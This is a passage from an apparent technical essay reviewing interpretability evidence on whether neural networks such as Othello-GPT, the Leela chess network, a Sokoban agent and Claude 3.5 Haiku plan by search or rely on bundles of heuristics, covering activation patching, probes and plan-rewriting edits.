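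The researchers' best guess is that Othello-GPT uses only independent heuristics, but they can't rule out that it has also learned a single compact algorithm. A reader of the Othello report questioned this contrast. An ordinary program for finding legal moves runs through a series of local checks, and if a network did all the checks at once, they would look like unrelated rules. The reader proposed asking whether a short description can generate the whole list of rules. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, which came out of a bachelor's thesis, gives some reason to think one can. It states its rules with one template: going from a square in some direction, a certain number of discs have to change color before the line ends. But the network may not use that template, even if researchers find it convenient. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) searches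 for such rules with decision trees, which predict a neuron's activity through a series of yes-or-no questions about the board.

### What to expect when parts are removed

The simplest model of a bundle is a sum. Rule *i* fires with strength *aᵢ*(*x*) on input *x* and gives *wᵢ*(*y*) votes to output *y*:

score(*y*) = Σᵢ *aᵢ*(*x*) × *wᵢ*(*y*)

Removing a rule should then change the score only on inputs that match its pattern, because its strength is already zero on other inputs. Removing two rules should change the score by the sum of their separate effects.

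Researchers need the scores to check the second prediction. Suppose four rules each give the right answer 3 votes, and the best wrong answer has 7. Without one rule, the right answer still wins, 9 to 7. Without two, it loses, 6 to 7. The votes add up, but someone who looked only at accuracy might think the two rules depended on each other. Similarly, in the arithmetic experiments, removing one type of heuristic left many answers right, and removing several matching types did far more damage. But both experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show whether the effects on the scores were additive.

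Real networks should fit the sum only roughly. Some of the arithmetic neurons respond to just one of the two numbers and pass information to later neurons, so removing them also changes which later rules fire.

A search with specialized parts would also pass the first test. If one part of a chess network proposed knight moves and another proposed rook moves, removing the first would hurt play only where a knight move mattered. Attention heads that respond to particular patterns of moves, like those in the Leela network, are therefore compatible with both accounts. A search can also pass the second test if both changes are made on the same route. The searcher in the maze adds up a penalty for each step, so raising the penalties for two steps changes the route's value by the sum of the two separate effects.

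### Can search be made of heuristics?

The forum post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) objects to Hubinger's argument that training favors search because search is simple. In that argument, "simple" means that the program is short, but a short program can take an enormous amount of time to run. A network has a fixed amount of computation for each output, so any computation it uses to evaluate candidates is unavailable for a better direct policy. The post suggests that training may well produce "a diffuse bundle of heuristics" instead, except on tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. Sokoban may be close to this kind of task.

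One reader replied that a network could learn many heuristics and use them to search more efficiently. The author agreed that search is a matter of degree. Part of the dispute was about the meaning of "search". The author used it to mean evaluating several candidates and returning the best, while John Wentworth, whose views the post criticizes, uses it to mean a general problem-solving algorithm. By Wentworth's standard, a system that compares two routes in one kind of maze might not be searching.

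*Searching for Searching for Search*, an essay mostly from 2022, argues that a network can't run a search of unlimited length in one pass, so it has to approximate one with a series of heuristics. Since search and its alternatives would then both be made of heuristics, the essay suggests looking for smaller operations, such as generating, evaluating, comparing and eliminating options. It says that finding one of these would be strong evidence of search. That seems too strong a claim for evaluation, at least, because a network like Leela's could compute its value output without considering a second option.

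*The Heuristics Hypothesis* (2024) makes the broadest claim, that all neural network computation is usefully seen as heuristics and that any search or planning is built out of them. It counts any simple logical or arithmetic operation as a heuristic, including picking the larger of two values. The post acknowledges that a large enough bag of heuristics can reproduce anything and that some versions of the hypothesis are unfalsifiable. Its more testable claim is that people will be able to understand the individual heuristics.

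Even if all of this is true, the distinction between search and a bundle of heuristics can still be meaningful. Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search allows a network to use heuristics to evaluate plans. But it also requires those heuristics to be organized so that the network compares plans, and this organization affects how the network should respond to combined edits.

Suppose a chess move can lead to a win through either of two lines, A and B, and each line needs two later steps. A searcher gives the move the value of its best line, so the move is worth 8 if at least one line works and 3 if neither does. An additive bundle has four rules, one for each step, and each rule adds 2 to the move's value. Researchers now edit the network's activations so that it represents some steps as impossible.

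| Steps made impossible | Searcher's score for the move | Additive rules' score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| One in A | 8 | 6 |
| Both in A | 8 | 4 |
| One in A and one in B | 3 | 4 |
| All four | 3 | 0 |

Only the number of edits matters for the additive rules, whereas for the searcher, two edits to the same line do nothing and one edit to each line removes the win. A defender of heuristics could propose rules that each require a whole line and add 4 votes. These would also respond differently to the two pairs of edits, but the first edit to line A would already lower the score to 4. Capping the total could fix that, much as a larger penalty did in the maze. To rule out such after-the-fact adjustments, researchers could fit the heuristic model to the effects of single edits and use it to predict the effects of combined edits before testing them.

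Interventions on arithmetic can reveal a shared step whose parts look like heuristics. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tests Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses many of the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The paper identifies 28 of these neurons in one layer. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons only lowered it to 86%. Taken alone, a neuron that tracks whether the sum is odd or even looks like a heuristic. But when the relevant activations from a question about months were copied into an unrelated addition problem, the model gave the sum from the months question in more than 60% of cases, sometimes with 100 added. We would not expect this if the model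 used separate rules for months and ordinary sums.

A similar test applies to a shared step for evaluating plans. If researchers find such a step using some lines of play, editing it should also change how the network ranks other lines.

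## Corrupting and removing future-move information in a chess network

Jenner and colleagues guessed that the Leela policy network would keep information about a future move on the squares that move uses, since the network computes an immediate move's score from that move's own squares.

In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6, the rook mates on h4 on the third move, counting both players' moves. The mate works because Black's pawn leaves h7 to capture the knight, which opens the line between the rook and Black's king in the corner. If a network looks ahead along this line, its choice of the knight move should depend on the activations on h4, even though neither the knight nor the rook is on that square when it chooses.

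### Puzzles and boards that fool a smaller network

Simple rules are enough for many chess puzzles, and a network that solved them that way would have no need to look ahead. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning first move and an annotated line of best play. To find the hard ones they used Little Demon 2, a chess network with 390,000 parameters against Leela's 109 million. A puzzle stayed in the set if it met three conditions:

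- Little Demon 2 gave each of the solver's moves a probability of 10% or less.
- Leela gave each of them at least 50%.
- Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, a sign that the reply is easy to predict.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the total. The researchers chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them to the later results. They do not claim that Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions.

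They then needed a second board for each puzzle, to supply the activations for patching. A very different board would change activations almost everywhere, so they looked for a small change that matters a great deal but not in an obvious way:

1. They made a few hundred candidate boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving some other piece to an empty square.
2. They kept the boards on which Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10%.
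3. They dropped boards on which Little Demon 2 also turned against that move, and boards that were clearly better for the player to move.
4. From the rest, they picked the board that changed Little Demon 2's move probabilities the least.

In the knight puzzle, the changed square is h6, between h4 and the king. A pawn there blocks the rook's check, so the sacrifice just loses a knight. A rule such as "favor knight checks near the enemy king" would apply equally to both boards, so its activations would be much the same in both runs and copying them across would have little effect. Patching with this board should therefore mostly detect calculations that respond to the blocked file.

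This screens out the rules that Little Demon 2 has learned, but Leela has about 280 times as many parameters. Leela could have a more detailed rule that recognizes this type of mate and checks that the file is clear, and the screening would not exclude such a rule.

### What corrupting h4 does

Jenner and colleagues patched activations from the changed boards into Leela's runs on the original puzzles, one square and one layer at a time. In the knight puzzle, the early layers were most sensitive to patching at h6, where the boards differ. The middle layers were most sensitive at h4, and the late layers at g6, where the knight lands.

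The same pattern held on average over all the puzzles. At layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88. The largest effect in each puzzle from patching any other square, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, averaged 0.55. This is a demanding control because it uses whichever of the 61 remaining squares mattered most in each puzzle.

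The log odds of a move with probability *p* are

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

At 50%, the log odds are 0. A drop of 1.88 takes them to −1.88, which corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + *e*^1.88), or about 13%. The effect on the probability depends on where it starts:

| Probability before | After a drop of 0.55 | After a drop of 1.5 | After a drop of 1.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 18% | 13% |
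| 90% | 84% | 67% | 58% |

A drop of 1.88 is large, but if Leela started at 90%, it would still play the right move.

The landing square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect of its own. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much calculation. They also point out that removing information about the opponent's best reply from Leela would not make its own move look worse, so the log odds need not fall.

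### How the information gets from h4 to g6

If Leela uses the rook's move to choose the knight's, something has to carry information from h4 to g6. The attention in each of Leela's layers is split into 24 *heads*, each with its own table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights that determine how much each square draws on each of the others. When the researchers patched the output of one head at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight in its table was the one that lets the first move's landing square draw on the third move's.

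The researchers set this weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. Leela has about 1.5 million attention weights, so an effect this large from one of them is good evidence that the route from the third move to the first matters. In most puzzles, however, the log odds fell by less than 1.5, and other heads may carry the same information.

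Another experiment tested whether Leela works out what a piece will do after its next move. The researchers found 78 heads that follow the movements of a knight, bishop or rook. In a "rook head", each square mostly draws on squares that a rook could reach from it. For each puzzle, the researchers took the heads matching the piece that makes the third move and stopped them from carrying information out of the square where it lands, except back to the square it came from. In the knight puzzle, this would leave Leela able to consider the rook's move to h4 but not what the rook would attack from there. They used only puzzles whose lines continue past the third move, so that the move still had consequences to work out.

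The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect. These controls test which piece the network associates with the square. If the blocking only damaged the attention in general, its effect would not depend on whether a rook or a knight was due to arrive there.

The specificity is weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. Most effects are smaller in these puzzles, and the result for L12H12 reverses, so that removing the other 4,095 weights does more damage than removing the one that links the third move to the first. The two squares are the same in 83% of the selected puzzles, usually because the reply captures a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before the selection.

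### Reading the third move

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. It compares the activations *h* at each square *y* with those at the first move's landing square, which is g6 in the knight puzzle:

score(*y*) = (*U h*(*y*)) · (*V h*(g6))

*U* and *V* are learned matrices that each reduce 768 activations to 32 numbers, and the probe picks the square with the highest score. Using activations after layer 12, the probe was right in 92% of puzzles it had not been trained on. The same kind of probe was right in 15% with a randomly initialized copy of Leela.

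Sandmann and colleagues, who study cases where late layers override a correct solution, repeated the analysis with the same filters. They got 23,601 solved puzzles and a probe accuracy of 90%.

The random network shows that the probe can't find the third move by itself, but it doesn't show how Leela finds it. A network that recognized a familiar mating pattern might also encode h4 in a way that a probe could read. Little Demon 2 would provide a stricter test, since it has learned chess but doesn't find the solutions. If a probe could find the third move there too, finding it in Leela would be weaker evidence of look-ahead.

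### Fifth and seventh moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to longer lines and sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The knight puzzle is labeled 112 because its first two moves land on one square and the third lands on another. In a 123 puzzle, all three squares differ.

Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the choice of the first move in most groups of puzzles. The seventh move seems to be near the limit, since patching its square had a small effect and a probe found it only slightly more often than in a random network. Probes could also find the opponent's moves, even though patching the landing squares of those moves had no significant direct effect.

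How much a future move mattered depended on the pattern of squares. Cruz describes three cases:

- **AAC:** the opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player then moves somewhere else. The last square has a strong effect.
- **ABC:** all three moves land on different squares. The effect is moderate.
- **ACC:** the opponent moves to a new square, and the player captures there. The effect is weak.

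The same order appeared for moves 1 to 3 and for moves 3 to 5. The fifth move therefore mattered a lot in 11223 puzzles, which end in AAC, but hardly at all in 11233 puzzles, which end in ACC. The order held only partly for the seventh move. L12H12 followed similar patterns, and in 11223 puzzles it carried information from the fifth move's square directly to the first's. There were exceptions, such as 12334 puzzles, where the head drew on the third move although the hypothesis predicted the fifth.

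Different heads also mattered in different positions. L12H12 mattered most in type 112 puzzles, especially those that ended in mate. L12H17, another head in the same layer, mattered more in five-move puzzles that did not end in mate. No single head had a strong effect in type 122 and 123 puzzles.

### Look-ahead or familiar patterns?

Cruz acknowledges that these experiments can't settle whether Leela plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching. I think the best evidence for look-ahead is that the network reuses L12H12. This head links the third move to the first, but it also responds to the same pattern when it occurs two moves later, which is harder to explain as a rule for one type of sacrifice. Some of those later moves may be possible only because of earlier captures, in which case the network needs some information about a future board. Even if it then applied a pattern detector to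 that board, it would still be looking ahead, because it would be using information about future moves to choose the present one.

Pattern detectors could explain the knight puzzle because much of its solution is already visible on the board. The king is in the corner, White's queen covers its escape square, only the h7 pawn can take the knight, the rook can reach h4, and the squares between are empty. One rule could check for this combination, mark h4 as a mating square and raise the knight move's score. A pawn on h6 would stop the rule from firing, corrupting h4 would erase its mark, and a probe could read the mark. Such a rule would also be specific to certain patterns and to mates, as many of the effects are. For this account to explain longer lines, the later pattern would usually have to be visible on the present board too. Researchers could check this by comparing five-move puzzles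 in which the first two moves make the later ones possible with those in which they don't.

Specialized heads are still compatible with look-ahead, and the weak results for 122-type and 123-type puzzles may only mean that the computation is spread across many heads. Some unusual positions give slightly more support to the detector explanation. Cruz searched 4 million Lichess puzzles for 112-type puzzles in which two different first moves both lead to mate on the third move, and found none. In simple handmade examples, Leela sometimes chose neither mate. Detectors trained on few such positions might well fail there, but so might a look-ahead mechanism that handles two lines badly.

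Researchers have found many features in newer chess networks that match named tactics. A *feature* here is a pattern of activation extracted with a simpler model trained to imitate parts of the network. *Chessformer* reports features for forks and pins. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a newer Leela network, and found a feature for squares where the opposing queen threatens immediate mate. When this feature was active, the description fitted 67% of the time, but the feature was active for only 10% of such threats. It may therefore detect a narrower pattern than its name suggests.

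*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) reports the effect of removing each attention head in Maia-3, a network that imitates human players of a chosen rating. At higher ratings, the heads that mattered for a move were deeper in the network on average. If the deeper heads were used to look further ahead, this shift should be larger for longer mates. But relative to the best alternative move, the shift was similar for mates in one, two and three (0.15, 0.10 and 0.12 layers) and close to zero for sacrifices. For knight forks against the king and queen, it was 0.51 layers. The type of tactic therefore predicted the shift better than the length of the line did. This fits the detector account, although a network that copies human moves may work differently from Leela, and a head's depth in the network doesn't show how many moves ahead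 it computes.

### Removing a plan and rewriting one

The interventions on Leela give good evidence that its play depends on specific information about future moves in many hard puzzles. They don't test counterfactual match. The activations copied onto h4 come from a board where the rook's mate fails, but the researchers neither chose a new plan for those activations to represent nor predicted which move Leela should play instead. They measured how far the correct move's log odds fell. In the maze, this would be like scrambling the information about the left route and finding that the agent goes left less often, which would happen with both the searcher and the additive rules. Cruz comes closer with puzzles that have two good lines, where corrupting one line's third move often favors the other line's first move, but this still removes a plan and doesn't write a new one.

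Two papers from 2026 do predict what an edit should make a chess network do. Lin and colleagues examine a position in which White's queen can checkmate at once by capturing on h7. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture. One feature marks squares that an opposing rook defends along its row. It is active on g7, where a knight blocks the rook, but not on h7. When the researchers copied the activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended that square too, the probability of the queen's capture fell to 9.3%.

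They also compared one of their edits with a real change to the board. Removing White's pawn from g2 raised the probability of the mate to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn in place but removing the feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6%, and the two rival moves fell to about 1% or less in both cases. The edit reproduced the effect of the real change on all three leading moves. However, this is one position, and both edits concern the present board. A bundle of heuristics would also react to a missing pawn or a defended square.

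Lin and colleagues also trace a mate in two with the same knight sacrifice and rook move to h4. Features for a rook attack are active on h4, and a feature in layer 14 passes information from there to g6. This describes the route in more detail, but they found it by removing features and measuring the effects, and did not insert a different third move.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, steered Maia-2, an earlier network that imitates human players. They chose positions where it blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. At the lowest ratings, it played the best move 14.4% of the time. Strengthening features for relevant concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, raised this to 42.7%, while strengthening random features raised it only to 16.3%. The edit therefore moved the network toward a move the researchers had specified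 in advance. But the concepts again describe the present board, so the result doesn't show that the network would follow a rewritten line of play.

Researchers could test Leela on positions with two possible sacrifices, each preparing mate on a different square, where only one of the mates works. They would write the working mate into the activations for the failing line and predict that Leela switches to that line's first move. Random edits of equal size should not cause this switch. Success would show that Leela acts on a represented future move, but a detector that marks the mating square could produce the same switch. To separate the two explanations, they could leave the mating square alone and edit the opponent's reply, so that Leela represents a different piece capturing the knight and the h7 pawn staying where it is. If Leela follows the line, it should stop representing mate on h4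 and favor the knight move less. A rule that only looks for a rook, a cornered king and a possible sacrifice would not respond to this edit. A rule that also worked out which piece would recapture and which file that would open might respond correctly, but it would then be calculating much of the line.

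## Rewriting the plan of a Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues wrote a new plan into the network of a Sokoban agent, which the Leela experiments had not done with theirs. They gave the agent a longer route than the one it would have taken and checked whether it solved the level by that route. Sokoban suits this experiment because the agent's memory has the same layout as the board, so researchers who want a box to leave a certain square in a new direction know which activations to change.

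### A plan made of arrows

Besides the probes for box pushes described earlier, Bush and colleagues trained a second set to predict whether the agent will step onto each square again, and in which direction. Drawn as arrows on the board, with no arrow for "never", both sets' predictions tend to form connected lines from boxes to targets and a path for the agent to walk. Some arrows are wrong, mostly in the agent's route, but these mistakes nearly always disappear later in the level.

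Probes trained on the raw board did much worse than probes trained on the activations, which suggests that the latter weren't just working out the arrows from the positions of the walls and boxes. Giving a probe the activations of the eight surrounding squares as well as the square's own hardly improved it, so the network seems to store each arrow at the square it belongs to.

The researchers also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of actions, such as "left, left, up". They trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. Each probe had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as a probe for arrows, but did only slightly better than probes that received just the board. The plan therefore seems to be stored square by square rather than as a list, so rewriting it means changing what the agent stores for individual squares.

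To write an arrow, the researchers steer the activations at that square with the probe's weights for it. If *g* stands for the activations and *w* for the weights for "down", the probe's reading for "down" changes from *w*·*g* to

*w*·(*g* + *w*) = *w*·*g* + ‖*w*‖²

The reading rises by ‖*w*‖² whatever its starting value. This may not be enough to make "down" the probe's top answer if another direction started much higher.

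### One edit from start to finish

In one set of levels, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by a short path or a long one. Without an edit, it takes the short path. Suppose the long path begins with a step down. The edit then works as follows:

1. The researchers choose one of the network's three layers.
2. Before every move, they add the "never" vector at each square of the short path.
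3. They also add the "down" vector at the first square of the long path, and stop once the agent has stepped onto that square.
4. The agent plays on to the end of the level.

The edit succeeds only if the agent takes the long path and then solves the level by pushing every box onto a target. An edit that only made the agent wander would fail this test.

The researchers write only one arrow on the long path, so the agent has to find the rest of the route itself. In the examples they show, the probe decodes a plan along the long path after four moves. The edit seems to have changed the agent's whole route, not just its first step.

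The second set of levels tests box routes. Three boxes stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short or a long route. The researchers mark the short route as one that no box will use, and write the first push of the long route at the box's starting square.

### Success rates and random vectors

Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels of each type and made eight versions of each level by rotating and reflecting it, for a total of 200 levels per type. They repeated every edit with five separately trained probes and with five random probes scaled to a similar size. The table gives the average success rate ± the standard deviation across each set of five probes.

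| Route and layer | Trained vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, layer 1 | 94.6% ± 0.5 | 33.7% ± 32.7 |
| Agent, layer 2 | 90.1% ± 1.9 | 29.8% ± 36.8 |
| Agent, layer 3 | 98.8% ± 0.0 | 27.8% ± 37.9 |
| Box, layer 1 | 56.2% ± 1.4 | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| Box, layer 2 | 72.7% ± 1.1 | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| Box, layer 3 | 80.6% ± 2.4 | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The trained vectors did better in every row, and the five trained probes gave almost the same result each time. The random vectors' results varied widely. Where their five success rates averaged 27.8%, the standard deviation was 37.9 points, so at least one set of random vectors must have sent the agent the long way in about 69% or more of the levels.

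The design of the levels may explain this, since they offer only two routes and the edit disturbs every square of the short one before every move. A random vector that makes the agent avoid those squares leaves it with only the long path. The success of the trained vectors on agent routes may therefore come more from disrupting the short path than from the arrow on the long one. The result for boxes at layer 3 is better evidence, because random vectors almost never worked there.

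The researchers also tried writing only the arrows, without the "never" marks. Success fell for both kinds of route, but much more for agent routes than for box routes. The researchers suggest that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding certain squares and relies less on avoidance when planning a route for a box. If so, the box arrows behave more like a plan that the agent carries out, and the 98.8% success rate for agent routes shows mainly that the agent avoids squares marked "never".

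Bush and colleagues also used edits to keep the agent from making a mistake. In another 200 levels, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target earns a point but permanently blocks the corridor. The agent normally solves none of these levels, but it solves the vast majority when the researchers make it wait a few steps before its first move.

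The researchers wrote an arrow for the agent's own route on the target at the corridor's mouth, as if it already planned to walk through, instead of making it wait. This edit worked very well at layer 2. It contained nothing about the box, which the agent had to push out of the way to solve the level. Writing the box's new direction at layer 2 worked no better than using random vectors, but at layer 3 it worked much better than the edit to the agent's route. The researchers suspect that the network checks for conflicts between its plans at layer 2 or just after it.

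The agent changed one part of its plan to fit another, so it did more than follow a written arrow. A heuristic against pushing boxes onto squares the agent is about to use could have the same effect, but it would take the agent's plan as its input, so it could not replace the plan as an explanation.

The same edits worked in other networks, though not always at the layers where the probes were most accurate. In an agent with nine layers, box edits succeeded much more often at layer 6 than at layer 8, even though the probe was slightly more accurate at layer 8. The later layer may hold a copy of the plan that the agent no longer revises.

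### Single pushes on hard levels

Bush's levels are simple and hand-built, with one obvious alternative to write in. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested their own agent on levels from a standard set that the agent can't solve by greedily placing the nearest box. At a given moment, they chose a new direction for the next push and checked whether the agent made that push. This measured the effect on one step, whereas Bush's experiments measured whether the agent completed a route.

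They found that adding the probe's vector was not precise enough for these levels, so they used the adaptive edit described earlier, with a target reading of 30 for box directions. Suppose the reading is 12 and the squares of the probe's weights add up to 4. Plain addition would raise the reading to 16. The adaptive edit adds 18/4 = 4.5 times the vector, which raises it to 30. If the reading were already 35, plain addition would raise it to 39, while the adaptive edit would leave it unchanged. They also set the readings for the other directions and for "never" to zero, so that the old arrow does not interfere with the new one.

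They tried this with four kinds of probe. The first column of results gives the probe's F1 score, which is high when the probe finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. The other columns give the share of edits that had the intended effect, under two scoring rules.

| What the probe reads | F1 score | Average | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
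| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target gets a box next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The agent's activations contain a fair amount of information about which box it will move next, but editing that information rarely changes which box it moves. The network may compute the next box from the box routes and then make little use of the result. A high F1 score was therefore a poor guide to whether an edit would work.

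The two scoring rules treat pushes into dead ends differently. Suppose the agent is about to push a box up, and the researchers can write "down", "left" or "right" instead. The average counts each attempt separately. The best-case score counts the situation as a success if at least one of the three attempts works without trapping the box in an obvious way. If two of the directions would trap the box and the agent accepts only the safe one, it scores 33% on average and 100% in the best case.

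Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best-case score to allow for the agent's resistance to dead-end pushes, which a good planner would share. But this score also gives each edit three chances. If every attempt had a 49.3% chance of working, regardless of whether the push was safe, the chance that at least one of three would work is

1 − (1 − 0.493)³ ≈ 87%

The reported 82.5% is a little lower than that, so the rise from 49.3% to 82.5% is not by itself evidence that the agent can tell safe pushes from unsafe ones. Separate success rates for the two kinds of push would show more directly whether it can.

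### Editing the path channels

A probe combines all the activations at a square, and some of them may only be correlated with the plan. In the 2026 version of their path-channel paper, Taufeeque and colleagues studied *channels* instead of using probes. A channel is one of a layer's 32 activations per square, taken across the whole board, so the three layers have 96 channels in total. The researchers inspected them one at a time and found that many map future movement. For example, one channel is active on squares from which the agent will push a box down.

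They call 59 of these *path channels*: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37, eight represent only the agent's next action, eight mainly mark the positions of targets and 21 have no clear meaning.

The researchers then changed the channels directly in 10,000 situations to make the agent do something other than what it was about to do. They again used best-case scoring.

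| Edited channels or probe | Success |
|---|---|
| Box channels | 86.3% ± 2.1 |
| Agent channels | 53.2% ± 2.1 |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% ± 1.9 |
| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% ± 0.4 |
| Next-action channels, across the board | 99.7% ± 0.2 |
| Box probe (2024) | 82.5% ± 2.5 |
| Agent probe (2024) | 20.7% ± 0.7 |

Direct edits worked far better than probe edits for the agent's movement. They still scored only 53.2%, because the channels for that movement matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the researchers included moves where it was. For boxes, the improvement is small and the margins of error overlap. The probe figures also come from hard levels, while the path-channel paper mostly uses medium ones, so the difference in difficulty could account for some of the gap.

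Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the representation found with the probes predicts the plan but is not quite the one the network uses. Adding a probe's vector also changes channels that happen to vary with the plan, which could weaken the edit or disturb something else.

The next-action channels have the highest scores in the table, but these scores are the least informative about planning. The channels collect the result of earlier calculations and pass it to the output. A network made entirely of heuristics would also have activations just before its output that determine its next move, and editing them would work nearly every time. The box channels are more informative because they represent pushes that may be dozens of moves away.

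### Erasing the stored paths

The researchers also tested whether the agent needs its stored paths. Erasing the contents of the path channels, using the type of ablation described earlier, reduced the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%.

Some of this difference could arise because more path channels were erased (59, compared with 37 other channels). As a control, the researchers erased a random 37 of the path channels. The solve rate fell by 41.3%, about four times the drop from erasing the 37 other channels.

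The control erases the same number of channels, but if path channels usually contain larger values than the others, setting them to zero is still a larger disturbance. Researchers could check this by choosing groups of channels whose erasure changes the activations by the same total amount.

Erasing the plan made the agent play much worse, so its play on these levels depends on work it did during earlier moves. This is hard to reconcile with a bundle of heuristics that starts afresh on each move. The additive rules in the maze, for example, use only the current board, so such an erasure would not have affected them. But erasing a plan does not show what the agent would do with a different one, and it would harm a plan executor's play at least as much as a searcher's.

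Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels in four more agents they trained separately, but the edits and erasures described here were done on a single agent.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the agent a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer in their talk slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. The route edits and erasures are good evidence that the agent has a plan and uses it. To count as searching, it must also judge its plans, and the best hints that it does come from edits that failed.

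### Pushes the agent will not make

In a typical case, the 2024 agent resisted pushing a box against a wall when the box's target was away from that wall. After such a push, the agent could slide the box along the wall but never get it off.

One explanation is that the agent works out what will follow from the push and rejects the push. A simpler one, which requires no look-ahead, is that a heuristic lowers the score of any push against a wall without a target. The path-channel paper mentions heuristics for preventing dead ends as one use of negative values in the channels for the next few moves.

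Contradictory information on the squares that Taufeeque and colleagues left unedited could also be the cause. Suppose the agent planned to push a box five squares to the right, and the researchers write "left" on its present square. The squares to the right still have their old arrows, and the square to the left is still marked "never". According to the path-channel paper, the network spreads the values in its path channels to neighboring squares at every stage of its calculation, so the old arrows could quickly weaken the new one.

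The network can reject some impossible routes. It puts negative values on walls, and when a route runs into a wall, these values spread back along the route and weaken its arrows until another route can replace it. In one large level, Taufeeque and colleagues made the values at a wall positive, and the represented route then went straight through the wall.

They repeated this in 512 levels, on planned steps that lost more than half their strength in a single move and had a negative value next to them. Making that value positive stopped the loss in 85.1% of cases for channels that represent distant moves, and in 48.9% for channels that represent the next few moves. This is good evidence that the agent checks whether a route is passable, which would count as evaluation by Bush's standard. It doesn't show that the agent foresees a trapped box, because a push that traps a box is legal and causes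 trouble only later.

The agent's behavior after an edit ends supports the same conclusion. In a nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the direction of a box for four moves, and the agent followed each edit. When they stopped on the fifth move, the agent switched from their path to a shorter one. Another level had two equally good paths. Without edits, the agent took three steps to the right, came back and went left. When the researchers wrote in one of the paths on the first move only, the agent followed it to the end.

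So the edited plan lasted when the alternative was no better and disappeared when a better one was available. An agent that evaluates its plans should behave this way. If it didn't evaluate them, the old arrows on other squares might have returned it to its original plan in both levels. But these are two hand-built levels, and the researchers edited the agent's direction in one and the box's in the other. In the level with equal paths, the first step along either path makes it the shorter one, so a simple preference for the nearer goal would also keep the agent on it.

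Bush's experiments can't answer this question because the researchers renewed the "never" marks before every move. The agent therefore never had a chance to return to the short route with its original information intact.

A better test would be to replace the whole plan with a bad one, leaving none of the old arrows. If the agent then pushed the box into the trap, the old arrows would be the likely reason for its earlier resistance. If it still resisted, researchers would have to rule out a veto. The corridor levels could help because the fatal push there puts a box onto a target, so a rule against pushing boxes up to bare walls would not prevent it. Researchers could let the agent wait until it had found the solution, then write the fatal push back in, along with a matching route for the agent. If the agent refused that push but followed equally large edits that only wasted moves, it would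 probably be using information about the blocked corridor.

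## Changing the words a language model is preparing to write

A language model has no squares to edit, so researchers try to change a word the model has yet to write. Rhyming poetry suits this well because the rhyme restricts the last word of a line but leaves the model fairly free to choose the words before it.

In the best-known experiment, from 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) retells its main example. The prompt was a line of verse, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" (patterns of activation, as in the chess experiments) were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also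 make the model end a line with "green", which neither rhymes nor suits the scene, by injecting a feature for that word.

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, reports that in a wider sample of 25 poems, the injected word appeared in the new line 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, so either the model doesn't always plan or their tools missed some of the features. The 70% includes any line that contains the injected word, even if the rest of the line doesn't lead up to it.

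### Why the words in the middle matter

Getting a model to end a line with a chosen word shows only that the edit controls the output. Jacopin's experiment on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, illustrates this. In one prompt, a line ends in "about" and the next stops one word short, at "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for words that rhyme with "about" and injected the feature for "around", trying every position in the prompt. At the last position, Gemma's probability of writing "around" rose from about 5 in 100 million to 45.7%. At the other positions, it hardly changed.

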